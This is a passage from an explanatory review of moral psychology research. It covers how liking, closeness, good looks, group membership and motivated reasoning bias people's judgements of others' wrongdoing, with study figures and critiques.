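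*Reevaluating the beautiful is moral stereotype* (Bocian, Szekely-Copîndean and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by members of the same group, cites these experiments as evidence that liking affects character ratings more than behaviour does, but the figures show that behaviour had the larger effect.

### Why conduct counts for more

Conduct should outweigh liking because it is much better evidence of whether someone is honest. Honest and dishonest people are about equally likely to prefer sitcoms, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and sharing that taste with someone should barely change how honest we think they are. But suppose 2% of honest employees and 20% of dishonest ones would alter a job sheet. The likelihood ratio for altering one is then 10 in favour of dishonesty.

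Suppose two people are judging the same employee. One likes her and starts at odds of 3 to 1 that she is honest, or 75%. The other has no such feeling and starts at even odds, or 50%. After learning about the job sheet, the first should be at 3 to 10, or 23%, and the second at 1 to 10, or 9%. The gap between them has narrowed from 25 percentage points to 14. The groundless part of the first person's opinion still raises the estimate, but by less, and more evidence of the same strength would shrink its effect further.

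Bad conduct is usually more informative than good conduct, because dishonest people also behave honestly much of the time. An honest employee would admit to being late, but a dishonest one might too if the lateness was obvious.

Participants seemed to sense the difference in quality. On a scale from 0 to 8, their certainty about the employee's character averaged 4.07 after seeing only the preferences and 5.45 after seeing only the conduct. They also revised their less certain impressions more. Reading about the job sheet lowered impressions based on preferences by 2.11 points, while seeing the preferences changed impressions based on the job sheet by only 0.68. Changes in certainty statistically accounted for part of this difference.

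The 0.68 is odd because it was a rise, and it was about as large when the employee's tastes clashed with the participant's as when they matched, which liking can't explain. Bocian and colleagues suspect that the preferences gave people further moral information, but it is not obvious why contrary tastes should have helped the employee as much as shared ones. Perhaps almost any harmless detail about a person makes them seem more than just a wrongdoer.

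Bad conduct removed the bias in the last experiment but did not reduce it in the video calls, probably because of its different effects on liking. After the video call, participants still liked the woman who had copied their expressions better, even when they knew she had altered her job sheet. In the last experiment, the news about the job sheet left people liking both kinds of employee about equally, and the difference in character ratings disappeared too. If that is the reason, facts about conduct correct a liking bias best when they also end the liking. They can easily do so when we like a stranger only for enjoying sitcoms, but one altered job sheet is unlikely to end our liking for a friend after years of goodwill.

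Bocian ran most of these experiments, largely with colleagues at one Polish university, so the figures would be more reliable if independent groups had repeated the experiments. Research on close relationships comes from several other groups.

### When a friend commits the crime

*Punish or Protect?* (Weidman, Sowden and colleagues, 2020) reports ten studies, with 2,847 participants, on what people would do if they saw someone they knew commit a crime. In the first, described by Warren (2019) in *When people close to us behave immorally*, participants named nine people, ranging from distant acquaintances, such as a postal worker, to those closest to them, such as a romantic partner. They imagined seeing each one commit an offence, which ranged from illegally downloading a file to burglary, and said whether they would tell the truth if a police officer asked whether they had seen anything.

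People were more willing to lie for someone close, and the difference was largest for the most serious crimes. A serious crime gives more reason to speak up, but it also puts more at stake for the friend, who loses far more if the police hear about a burglary than about an illegal download. The same pattern appeared for sexual harassment, in cases ranging from whistling to groping.

Walter Sowden, one of the researchers, explained in an article for the SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, that the team had considered two explanations. People might think that a crime is less bad when a friend commits it, or they might think it just as bad but have a personal stake in the outcome. The answers supported the personal stake. In three of the studies, people who imagined someone close committing the crime generally rated it as just as immoral as those who imagined a distant acquaintance.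 They said that lying was in their own interest as well as their friend's, and that they would deal with the friend themselves. (They were less inclined to lie when they thought about the situation in the third person.)

So closeness changed what people said they would do more than how wrong they thought the act was. Lying to the police is much harder to defend as loyalty than paying for a friend's lawyer, because it stops other people, including the burglary victim, from finding out what happened.

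Other evidence suggests that moral judgement itself does soften. Rachel Forbes and Jennifer Stellar examined more ordinary wrongs in four studies with more than 1,100 people. According to Neuroscience News' *We Are More Forgiving When People Close to Us Misbehave*, some participants spent 15 days logging the moral transgressions they witnessed. When the offender was a close friend, partner or relative, they felt less anger, contempt and disgust, rated the person as more moral, and were less keen to punish or criticise. They also felt more shame, guilt and embarrassment themselves. Close others committed about half of the acts in the diary, according to an SPSP summary of the research, so this leniency applies to a large share of the wrongs that people see.

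The acts recorded in a diary study vary, so the friends may have done milder things than the strangers did. But in one of Forbes and Stellar's other studies, everyone read about the same invented wrongs, such as stealing from a charity collection jar, and the results were similar.

In another study, participants came to the laboratory with a partner or close friend, or were paired with someone they barely knew. The two sat in separate rooms, answered questions about themselves and exchanged answers. The experimenters added false answers in which the other person admitted to lying, plagiarising or acting selfishly. Again, people were more lenient towards those close to them, but less so than in the other studies. Forbes suggests that it hurt to learn of a loved one's misdeed from a researcher.

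One possible reason the verdict softened here but not in Weidman's studies is that the acts here were less serious. Everyday selfishness is easier to interpret kindly than a burglary you have watched. Forbes and Stellar did not study extremely serious acts, so nobody has tested this explanation directly.

It is also unclear whether imagined cases overstate or understate how protective people are. Warren reports that Weidman's team thought participants might underestimate how readily they would lie for someone they love. The library experiment supports that suspicion, because the students who only imagined a favour did not account for the warmth it would produce. But when Forbes and Stellar used real pairs of people and misdeeds that seemed real, the leniency was weaker than in imagined cases.

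### Protection and punishment

How far people protect a friend depends on where they live. *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others* (Baldwin, Berg and colleagues, 2024) notes that more than 25 earlier experiments found that Americans consistently protect people close to them, with an effect size (*d*) of about 0.9 for serious acts. In the 2024 study, 361 Americans and 336 Japanese people answered the police officer's question by rating from 1 to 6 how likely they would be to protect the offender.

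| Willingness to protect the offender (1 to 6) | Close | Distant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.51 | 3.45 | 1.06 |
| Japan | 3.56 | 3.15 | 0.41 |

Given the spreads that Baldwin and colleagues report, the gap is a *d* of about 0.6 for Americans and about 0.3 for Japanese participants. The two groups treated distant offenders much alike but differed over close ones. Americans were more likely to consider keeping quiet loyal, while Japanese participants were more likely to consider it loyal to tell the officer. Further studies traced the difference to concern for society. The cultural difference disappeared when Japanese participants imagined being the victim themselves, so that society's interests mattered less.

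This makes it harder to treat protecting a friend as a fixed feature of human nature. It also shows why appealing to loyalty doesn't settle what to do, since two people can both be loyal to a friend and only one of them will talk to the police.

People who are reluctant to report a friend may still want to punish the friend themselves. In five experiments with 2,170 people, Tepe and Faber (*The Relational Nature of Punishment*, 2026) compared support for punishment by the authorities with the desire to punish personally. When someone close had wronged a third person, participants wanted less punishment from the authorities than they did for a distant offender, but they wanted to punish the person more themselves and were more likely to confront them directly. Both tendencies were stronger in closer relationships and appeared for acts of varying seriousness.

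These participants would seem lenient if asked only about reporting, and severe if asked only about confrontation. Those in Weidman's studies had also promised to confront their friends, which on its own could have been an excuse for lying. Tepe and Faber's results make that promise look more sincere, at least as an intention. But for the victim, a private confrontation is a poor substitute for reporting, because it leaves no record, may bring no compensation, and lets someone with a friendship to protect decide how harsh to be.

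### The halo effect

Liking affects much more than moral judgements. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike published an analysis of army officers' ratings of their men on separate qualities, including physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The ratings agreed too closely. An officer who thought highly of a man's physique also tended to think highly of his intelligence and character, as if he had based every rating on one general impression. Thorndike called this a halo, and the *halo effect* now means the influence of one good or bad impression of a person on judgements of their unrelated traits.

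Ratings of different qualities can be correlated without a halo effect, because the qualities themselves may be correlated. A healthy, well-fed recruit may really be better at several things. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson avoided this problem by filming two interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a Belgian accent. He was warm towards his students in one and cold and distrustful in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his looks, mannerisms and accent appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating, although his looks and accent were the same in both.

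The students denied that their liking for the instructor had affected how they rated his accent, and some who had seen the cold version believed the reverse, that his accent and manner had made them dislike him. The same confusion can arise in moral judgement. Someone may sincerely say that they dislike a colleague because of the colleague's shifty manner, when they only began to find it shifty after they came to dislike the person.

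### Good looks and moral character

The evidence is mixed on whether the good impression made by beauty spreads to judgments of honesty and other moral traits. In their 2025 paper, Bocian and colleagues describe a review that pooled 76 studies and found that good looks strongly raised ratings of social competence, but had only a weak effect on ratings of integrity and none on ratings of concern for others. By contrast, Christoph Klebl and colleagues found in 2021 that looks affected ratings of moral traits more than ratings of other traits.

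Bocian and colleagues then ran larger experiments in three countries. The 788 American and 1,913 Polish participants each saw one man's face and one woman's, either both highly attractive or both moderately attractive. They rated how ethical, principled, honest and trustworthy each person seemed, how sociable and vain each person looked, and how much they liked each person.

| Moral character of women's faces (1 to 7) | Highly attractive | Moderately attractive | *d* |
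|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.56 | 4.16 | 0.43 |
| Poland | 4.34 | 3.85 | 0.49 |

For men's faces the differences were under half as large, and neither was statistically significant. In both countries, looks affected ratings of sociability more than ratings of morality, which agrees with the older review but not with Klebl. Believing that people get what they deserve made no difference, although a 1987 experiment had suggested it would.

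Bocian and colleagues next tested whether liking explained the effect. When participants considered two women's faces equally sociable and equally vain, the more attractive one still had an advantage of 0.25 points in the United States and 0.11 in Poland. When the analysis also accounted for how much participants liked each woman, the advantage fell to −0.02 and 0.05, neither distinguishable from zero.

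Although the effect of beauty disappeared in the statistical analysis, attractive women still received higher moral ratings, and the analysis suggests this was because people liked them more. Someone who wants to correct for a woman's looks would therefore do better to ask how much they like her than how pretty she is. In the same analysis, however, among men whom participants liked equally and found equally sociable and vain, the more attractive ones seemed *less* moral, by about 0.4 points in the United States and 0.15 in Poland.

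Statistical adjustment can't prove that liking comes first, since people may also like a face because it looks honest. Bocian and colleagues found no support for that reverse path, but their result lost statistical significance in the American sample when they left out unusual responses.

For a stronger test, the researchers varied liking directly in the third experiment. They showed 1,094 British participants a highly or moderately attractive woman and her answers to the 17 questions about preferences. As before, participants rated the woman's character higher when her answers matched theirs (5.00, compared with 4.69). But this time they rated the highly attractive woman's character lower than the moderately attractive woman's (4.73, compared with 4.96).

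Bocian and colleagues argue that the information about preferences suppressed the usual effect of beauty. However, every participant received that information, so the experiment can't show what effect the faces alone would have had. The other ratings suggest a simpler explanation. Participants liked the two women about equally, so beauty could not have had its usual effect by increasing liking, and they considered the more attractive woman distinctly vainer (3.80, compared with 3.15).

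The researchers also wonder whether British people value modesty more, or whether participants who think of themselves as average-looking felt closer to the average-looking woman. The choice of faces may also have affected the result, because an expression or hairstyle can make a particular woman look vain, but earlier researchers had found the usual advantage for beauty with the same materials. The experiments in the three countries used very few faces, all of them white, so they are weak evidence of how looks affect moral judgements of people in general.

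## Favouring one's own group

People can favour someone they have never met just because they belong to the same group. In psychology, the *in-group* is the group a person counts as their own, and the *out-group* is everyone else. This favouritism is hard to study in families, churches and political parties, because their members also have shared memories and interests, and old quarrels with outsiders. Around 1970 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel avoided this problem by inventing groups whose members had none of these.

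### Groups that mean nothing

In the first experiment, which Tajfel described in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (1970), 64 schoolboys in Bristol guessed how many dots they had seen on a screen. The experimenters told each boy privately that he belonged with the "overestimators" or the "underestimators", but assigned the labels at random. In a second experiment, they told each boy that he had preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. No boy knew who else was in his group.

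Each boy then sat alone with a booklet of tables and divided points between two other boys, whom he knew only by a code number and a group label. According to Lumen Learning's textbook, the boys thought the points would decide how much each of them was paid, but nobody could give points to himself. A boy therefore earned nothing directly by favouring his own group.

The tables forced the boys to choose between aims that usually go together. Here are five of the thirteen options in one of them:

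| Points for | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A boy in one's own group | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| A boy in the other group | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |

A boy should choose E if he wants his own group to earn as much as possible, or if he wants the two recipients to earn the most between them. He should choose C if he wants equality. The only reason to choose A is to put his own group ahead of the other, even though the recipient in his group gets 12 points fewer than under E.

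The experimenters also used the same table with the two rows swapped, so that E gave 25 points to the boy's own group and 19 to the other. In that version, E gives his group both its highest earnings and its biggest lead. A boy who cares only about his own group's earnings will pick E both times. If he picks E in the swapped version but an option closer to A in the original, the distance between his two choices shows how much he will give up to keep the other group behind.

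In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971), Tajfel and his co-workers reported that boys favoured their own group even though only a fairly irrelevant label separated it from the other. FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect* notes that some of the boys' choices gave their own group fewer points in order to widen its lead. Lemyre and Smith later counted more than 20 experiments in which a trivial label was enough to produce favouritism under certain conditions.

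### Helping insiders and harming outsiders

Choosing A leaves the outsider with less than he could have had but takes nothing from him. The motive could be hostility or just a wish to win. Research on cooperation suggests that most favouritism comes from generosity to insiders.

Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, pooled experiments in which people could give something up to benefit someone else. People cooperated more with members of their own group than with outsiders, a small to medium effect (*d* = 0.32). Balliet and colleagues concluded that the difference came from extra help for the in-group, not from treating outsiders worse.

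The gap was 0.19 in games where one person decides how much to give another, and 0.42 in games where each person's earnings depend on what both do. It was also larger when both players knew which groups they belonged to than when only one did. These patterns suggest that people favour insiders partly because they expect something back. A player who alone knows that the two share a group can't expect the other to return a favour because of it. Zhang, Qi and Zhao (2025), in *The influence of social value orientation and group relations on fairness norms*, describe a theory along these lines, that people help insiders to keep a good reputation in the group and avoid exclusion from it. The theory doesn't easily explain the gap of 0.19, since some favouritism remains when the recipient can do nothing in return.

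Shared moral beliefs seem likely to turn generosity to insiders into hostility to outsiders, because people who disagree with us about right and wrong can look like bad people. Grigoryan, Seo and colleagues tested this in *Helping the ingroup versus harming the outgroup* (2023) with a game between two teams of four. Each player could spread 10 units of money over four options.

| What one unit does | For the player | For each teammate | For each outsider |
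|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Help one's team | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Help one's team and harm the other | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Help everyone | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

This game separates help from harm more cleanly than Tajfel's tables. The harmful option benefits a player's own team exactly as much as the option above it, so its only additional effect is to make the outsiders lose.

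In the first full study, with 396 people, the experimenters told half the players that their teammates judged right and wrong by criteria similar to their own and that the other team used different ones. They told the rest that their teammates shared their taste in paintings. The moral teams gave more to their own side than the art teams did (*d* = 0.45), but they also gave more to everyone (0.25) and spent less on harming the other team (−0.29). But only the moral teams had just filled in a questionnaire about right and wrong, which may have made them more generous.

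In the next study everyone filled in the questionnaire, and the differences in spending disappeared. Both kinds of team spent about 1 unit in 10 on harm. That may overstate their malice, because a third of the people recruited had failed a test of their understanding of the game, and some who passed may still have been confused. The moral teams still showed a stronger preference for their own side in their feelings. On a 100-point scale, they rated their own team 19 points more warmly than the other, compared with 9 points for the art teams. Most of that difference came from the moral teams' greater warmth towards their own side.

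*"Do the Right Thing" for Whom?* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues, 2020) also found that shared morals strengthen favouritism. In the study, 502 Americans divided 100 points between an insider and an outsider. They gave the insider an average of 57 points when the groups were based on shared answers to non-moral questions, and 62 when they were based on shared moral views. Telling people to do what they thought was morally right reduced favouritism on average but increased it for a sizeable minority, who presumably think that helping one's own group is right.

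These results conflict with research on real groups. Grigoryan and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which supporters of German political parties were more willing to harm the other side when moral beliefs divided the groups. The researchers suspect that moral disagreement leads to harm only when it comes with a threat. An opponent of abortion and a supporter of abortion rights can't both get the society they want, whereas a stranger who "uses different criteria" poses no such threat. Their experiments did not vary threat, so this is a guess, but it fits the evidence on moral verdicts.

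### Excusing an unfair act

Giving members of one's own group more money is different from judging their wrongdoing more leniently. In 2007, Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno tested for leniency using the same meaningless division into overestimators and underestimators.

In one experiment, participants had to assign one task to themselves and another to a stranger. One task was a short survey and a picture game that took 10 minutes, and the other was 45 minutes of logic puzzles and tedious mental rotation (Jones, 2011). Participants could leave the decision to chance, but most took the easy task. They rated the fairness of their choice at about 4 on a seven-point scale, while people who watched somebody else make the same choice rated it at about 3. But when that person belonged to the watcher's own arbitrary group, the watcher was as lenient as people were towards themselves. Northeastern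 University (2007), where both researchers worked, announced the result as a "fundamental bias in moral judgment".

That claim rested on only 76 participants. Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, repeated the experiment online with 610 people and did not get the original result. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*, participants generally considered an outsider's selfish choice as fair as their own or an insider's. Only those who identified strongly with their new group favoured insiders. The online version gave the unlucky person 20 minutes of logic problems instead of 45, so there was less unfairness to excuse. Still, the larger experiment is the better guide, and it suggests that an arbitrary group label alone has little effect on most people's moral judgments.

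Political labels had a clearer effect. In a second experiment, Robertson and colleagues divided 606 Americans into Democrats and Republicans. Participants judged the selfish choice less fair when someone from the other party had made it, even though the task had nothing to do with politics. Here the bias came from harshness towards outsiders, and it was no greater among strong partisans than weak ones. A Democrat might have reasons to expect selfishness from a Republican, but those aren't reasons to judge a Republican's selfish choice more harshly than the same choice by a Democrat.

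In these experiments the unfair act benefited only the person who did it. When a questionable act benefits the whole group, its members have a further motive for leniency, as the students in the Polish library did when the librarian waived their fines. In *Moral Tribalism*, Bocian, Cichocka and Wojciszke (2021) found that moral judgements of such acts depended on *collective narcissism*, a belief that one's group is exceptional but does not get the recognition it deserves. Knowing that someone feels they belong to a group is therefore not enough to predict whether they will excuse acts that benefit it.

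### Partisans judging the same material

In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018) surveyed 951 visitors to a website. Democrats and Republicans each described the average member of the other party as considerably more biased than the average member of their own. To find out who was right, the researchers pooled 51 American experiments with a total of 18,815 participants.

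In all the experiments, people saw nearly identical material that either suited their politics or did not. In one, they read a welfare policy that either Democrats or Republicans in Congress supposedly supported. In another, they rated the methods of a study on whether the death penalty deters murder, and only the study's results differed between versions.

People rated the material more favourably when it suited their side. The average correlation (*r*) between political fit and rating was 0.245, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.5. The correlation varied widely, from almost nothing in some experiments to 0.70 in the one on welfare. It was about twice as large in published studies (0.27) as in unpublished ones (0.14), so the true average may be somewhat lower than 0.245.

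Most of these experiments were about policies or evidence rather than moral conduct. Five experiments on the behaviour of presidents, which averaged 0.29, and one on campaign tricks, at 0.19, came closest to testing moral judgement. Partisans therefore seem to favour their own side about as much when judging politicians' conduct as when judging their proposals.

The average bias was almost the same on the left (0.235) as on the right (0.255), but the two sides differed more in some individual experiments. In one on health care, conservatives scored 0.45 and liberals 0.11. In another, on several social policies, liberals scored 0.54, while conservatives leaned slightly against the material that suited them.

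In *False Equivalence* (2019), Baron and Jost rejected the conclusion that the two sides are equally biased. They argued that most of the researchers had not set out to compare left and right, and had chosen topics and methods that were unlikely to reveal a difference. In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), Ditto's team replied that researchers who aren't testing a comparison have no reason to bias it, which they saw as an advantage. They added that the topics included many of the most contentious ones in American politics. But nobody has a list of all political disagreements from which to draw a fair sample, so the finding of equal bias applies only to the topics that researchers happened to study.

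Baron and Jost's other objection matters more for anyone trying to identify bias. They argued that it is rational to judge new information by what you already believe, so a different rating need not be a bias. Ditto's team answered that a prior belief should affect your conclusion, but that you should assess the strength of the new evidence separately. Otherwise you count the prior belief twice, as in the cash box example. The team had therefore excluded experiments that measured only people's general opinions after they read the material.

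Ditto's team are right about double counting, but their rule is too strict. You are right to doubt a thermometer that shows 50 degrees in a snowstorm, and a study that contradicts something well established may also be wrong. Party support can also be informative. If Democrats in Congress back a welfare policy, a Democrat who has read only a summary of it has some reason to expect that the details will suit her. Such excuses are weaker in moral cases where the act is fully described. If two candidates play the same dirty trick for the same reasons, you learn nothing more about how bad the trick was from knowing their parties. Partisans can still judge the two differently by assuming worse motives in an opponent, or by changing the principle they apply.

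### Being harsher on one's own

People sometimes show the opposite of favouritism and judge a wrongdoer from their own group more severely than an outsider who did the same thing. José Marques and colleagues described this *black sheep effect* in 1988. The usual explanation is that the insider damages the group's reputation, which an outsider does not, and that members condemn him to show that he does not represent them.

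Many of the experiments on this effect were tiny, though textbooks present it as a reliable finding. Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues (2023), in *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment*, point to one that divided 37 people among four conditions and another that divided 28 between two. With so few people, only a very large difference will reach statistical significance. If journals publish mainly significant results, the published effects will be much larger than the real one.

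Bonetto and colleagues therefore pooled six larger experiments with 1,132 people in the United States and France. In three of them, Americans read about a fight at the 2016 Olympics started by either American or foreign basketball fans. They said how much they blamed the fans who started it and how large a fine those fans should pay. In the French experiments, participants judged someone with homophobic or arrogant views who was either similar to them or different in age or nationality. Overall, the difference between judgements of insiders and outsiders was close to zero (*d* = −0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.07).

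This result counts equally against a general black sheep effect and a general tendency to excuse insiders. The groups may not have mattered enough to the participants. A 21-year-old French student probably doesn't feel disgraced by another 21-year-old's opinions, and few Americans have much to lose from the conduct of some basketball fans. None of the six experiments exactly repeated an earlier one, so a black sheep effect could still exist where a group's reputation is at stake.

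Zhang and colleagues conclude from earlier reviews that leniency towards insiders is more common than harshness. In their own experiment, a card draw supposedly assigned 46 Chinese students to a red or a blue group. The students could accept or reject offers to share some money, and a rejection left both sides with nothing. Students who generally cared about other people's earnings accepted more unfair offers from insiders than from outsiders. Among those who cared mainly about their own earnings, the difference in how they treated the two groups did not clearly depend on whether the offer was fair. Generous people may therefore be the ones who tolerate more unfairness from insiders, but the sample is too small to rely on.

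The results of punishment experiments also depend on which responses they allow. Loustau, Glassman and colleagues (2024) review experiments with conflicting results, including some that found no clear effect of group membership. They note that people can also respond to a wrong by refusing to deal with the wrongdoer again. Someone who never fines a member of their own group but stops working with them will look lenient in an experiment that offers only fines.

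### Judges in real courts

Judges have a duty to ignore group membership, and their decisions have real consequences. Where courts assign cases more or less at random, whether a defendant faces a judge from the same group is a matter of chance, as in a randomised experiment.

Moses Shayo and Asaf Zussman (2011), in *Judicial Ingroup Bias in the Shadow of Terrorism*, studied Israeli small claims courts between 2000 and 2004, during the second Palestinian uprising. A claim was 17% to 20% more likely to succeed when the judge, Jewish or Arab, shared the claimant's ethnicity. The bias was stronger when there had been more terrorism near the court in the previous year.

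Elliott Ash, Sam Asher and colleagues examined more than 5 million criminal cases for *In-group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (2021) and found almost no sign that defendants did better with a judge of their own religion or gender. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect even a fifth as large as most earlier studies had reported. In *Judges, Juveniles, and In-Group Bias* (2017), Briggs Depew, Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan found the reverse of favouritism in American juvenile courts, where Black and white juveniles were both more likely to be locked up by a judge of their own race than by one of the other race.

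Conflict between the groups explains some of these differences, whereas a duty to be impartial can't, since all the judges had one. Conflict fits the rise in bias near terrorist attacks, and the finding that party members judged outsiders harshly while people with meaningless labels mostly did not. But it can't be the whole explanation, because India has plenty of religious conflict and its judges still showed no overall bias. Perhaps the conflict has to be recent and close enough for a judge to have it in mind while hearing the case.

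Concern for their group's reputation could explain why juvenile court judges were harsh towards young offenders of their own race. Court records can't confirm this, because they don't include the judges' feelings. Judges might equally have been strict because they saw something of themselves in these young people and were concerned for them.

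## Motivated reasoning about right and wrong

People who want to excuse a friend or condemn an opponent usually believe that the facts support their verdict, and seldom feel that they chose it to suit themselves. A judge who favours a claimant from their own group, for example, must still give reasons for the ruling, and those reasons may look sound.

Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. So they search their memory for facts and rules that support it, and sometimes combine these into new theories. A student who wants to believe that she will do well at university may recall more of her successes than her failures, and work out why her personality suits academic work. She could have used her failures to argue the opposite, but she doesn't notice that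 her search was one-sided, so her conclusion seems objective to her.

Because people need a case for what they believe, strong evidence can still force them to accept conclusions they dislike. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the field, notes that wishes seem to affect reasoning most when the information is ambiguous. Moral judgement involves plenty of ambiguity, since nobody can observe another person's motives directly and respectable moral principles often conflict.

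Later evidence suggests that memory plays a smaller role than Kunda thought. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, people remember information that suits them only slightly better than information that doesn't, perhaps because an awkward fact is worth remembering if you expect to have to answer it. Someone who likes a politician may forget a scandal or remember it together with an excuse. The evidence is clearer that people rate the information in front of them more favourably when it suits them.

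### Changing the facts or changing the principle

According to *Motivated Moral Reasoning* (Ditto, Pizarro and Tannenbaum, 2009), our wishes can alter a moral verdict by changing either how accountable the person seems for the act or the principle by which we judge it. Either change could alter our verdict on the presenter in the earlier example, who left a co-author's name out of a plan for the board.

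| Point at issue | If we like the presenter | If we dislike the presenter |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Nerves made them forget | They left the name out on purpose |
| Control | The chair cut the talk short | They had weeks to prepare the slides |
| Foresight | Nobody knew the board would award a bonus that day | Anyone could see who would get the credit |
| Principle | The board approved the plan, which helps both authors | Credit belongs to whoever did the work, whatever the result |

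Intention, control and foresight all affect how accountable the presenter is. Most entries in the two columns can be true together. A presenter we like also had weeks to prepare the slides, and the chair may have cut short the talk of one we dislike. Each column could be entirely true and still be one-sided, because the judge stopped looking after finding enough entries.

People can check claims about accountability. If a saved draft shows that our friend deleted the name the night before, we can no longer blame forgetfulness or the chair. But we can still say that the deletion served everyone because boards prefer a plan with one confident author. We can't refute this defence with a draft, because it relies on a principle about what matters.

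A *rationalisation* is a reason that supports a verdict but did not produce it. It may be a good argument, so finding no flaw in someone's reasoning doesn't show that the reasoning led to the verdict.

In *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto review evidence that people adjust their judgments of accountability to fit their wish to blame. People consider a side effect more intentional when it harms the environment than when it helps, even if the action is identical. In a 2014 study by Clark and colleagues, students who believed that a classmate had cheated in an exam expressed more belief in free will than students who had not heard of any cheating. One classmate's cheating is almost no evidence of whether people in general act freely. More likely, the students wanted to hold the cheat responsible, and belief in free will let them do so.

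In *A New Science of Morality, Part 6*, David Pizarro (2010) recalls his parents switching between moral principles. When he asked them whether it had been wrong to drop atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, they answered that the bombs had shortened the war and saved lives. On other occasions they told him that the ends never justify the means.

Such inconsistency doesn't prove that people's wishes shaped their judgment. As Rai and Holyoak (2011) point out, when we call someone a hypocrite, we assume that two cases are morally alike, but the other person may honestly think they are not. Pizarro's parents may have believed that a world war is different from ordinary life. To show that people switch principles to suit themselves, researchers need two cases that the participants regard as morally alike.

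### One life for many

Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should count in deciding whether to harm that person for a greater good. Of the students, 87% said race should not count, and 87% said the same of nationality. Liberals and conservatives did not reliably differ on this.

In the first experiment, 88 other students read a version of the footbridge dilemma in which someone pushes a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. Half read that the man was Tyrone Payton, a stereotypically Black name, and that his death saved members of the New York Philharmonic. The other half read that he was Chip Ellsworth III, a stereotypically white name, and that his death saved members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Participants rated how justified and how moral the sacrifice was. They also rated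 general statements, such as that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save more people.

Liberals were more willing to accept the sacrifice and the reasoning behind it when the victim was Chip. More conservative participants answered much the same whichever victim they read about, but they were conservative only relative to a sample that leaned left.

The two versions differed in who was saved as well as who died, so the next experiment changed only the victim's name. 176 students and members of the public read about someone throwing a fatally injured man off an overcrowded lifeboat to stop it sinking. Again, liberals accepted the sacrifice more readily when the man was named Chip. When asked, 92% of the members of the public said they would have answered the same way if the man had been of another race.

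A third scenario had the opposite political slant. Early in the Iraq war, 144 students read either about American forces attacking insurgent leaders and killing Iraqi civilians, or about insurgents attacking American forces and killing American civilians. In both versions the attackers foresaw the deaths but did not intend them, and argued that the attack would save more lives. Conservatives accepted this argument more readily when the dead civilians were Iraqi. Liberals leaned slightly the other way, but not reliably.

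| Scenario | What differed between versions | Whose answers changed | Approximate *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | The man sacrificed and the people saved | Liberals | 1.0 |
| Lifeboat | The man's name | Liberals | 0.5 |
| Iraq | The attackers and the civilians killed | Conservatives | 0.6 |

These values of *d*, calculated from the published test statistics, are for people moderately to the left or right of the average participant. The gap was smallest in the lifeboat experiment, which had the cleanest comparison of the three.

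To check whether the liberals believed that a Black man's life should count for more, for instance because of past injustice, Uhlmann and colleagues gave both versions of the footbridge dilemma to another 38 students, half of them in each order. If these students had believed that race should count, they would have answered the two versions differently. But 24 of them gave identical answers, and the rest changed theirs only slightly. All of the students said that race should not count.

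However, the order affected the liberals' answers. Those who read about Tyrone first tended to reject the sacrifice, and then rejected it for Chip too. Those who started with Chip were more accepting, and remained so when they read about Tyrone. The first name seems to have influenced which principle they chose, and they then applied it consistently. Uhlmann and colleagues conclude that people sincerely believe such principles apply generally. Pizarro also mentions that people may be embarrassed to contradict themselves, which would produce the same pattern in those who had noticed what the experiment was about.

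The researchers see their results as support for Haidt's view that the verdict comes first and the argument afterwards, though they allow that principles sometimes do guide judgement. Their evidence has several weaknesses:

- The samples were small. In three of the four experiments described so far, chance alone would produce a result as strong as the main one about 3 times in 100, which is only just inside the usual limit of 5. In the experiment with 38 students, the analysis also appears to have counted each person's two answers as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it was.
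- Each main result combined ratings of the particular act with ratings of the general statements. It is therefore unclear how much people changed their principles and how much they changed only their verdict on the case.
- "Chip Ellsworth III" sounds rich as well as white, so some participants may have been reacting to privilege.
- There appears to be no published direct replication.

Retellings can make the findings look neater than they are. In his talk, Pizarro says that conservatives showed the reverse preference in the footbridge dilemma and that liberals did in the Iraq scenario, but the paper found no reliable effect in either case. Ditto, a co-author, later cited the work as evidence that left and right are similarly biased, which his team also concluded from its pooled analysis of partisan bias. But each scenario reliably affected only one side's judgments, so this comparison, too,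 depends on the choice of topics.

### When beliefs about harm follow the verdict

Someone who changes principles has at least accepted that two considerations conflict. People can also avoid the conflict by adjusting their beliefs about the consequences. When Nebraska's legislators voted to abolish the death penalty in 2015, opponents of the death penalty said it was immoral and did not deter crime. The governor said it fitted his religion and made the public safer. Neither side seemed to think that doing what was right meant giving up something good.

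People bring their beliefs about the facts into line with their sense of right and wrong, which Liu and colleagues call *moral coherence*. In a survey of more than 1,500 people, they first asked how moral the death penalty was regardless of its effects, and then what effects people expected it to have. They did the same for embryonic stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching school students about condoms. On every issue, the more immoral people considered the policy in itself, the fewer benefits and the more drawbacks they expected.

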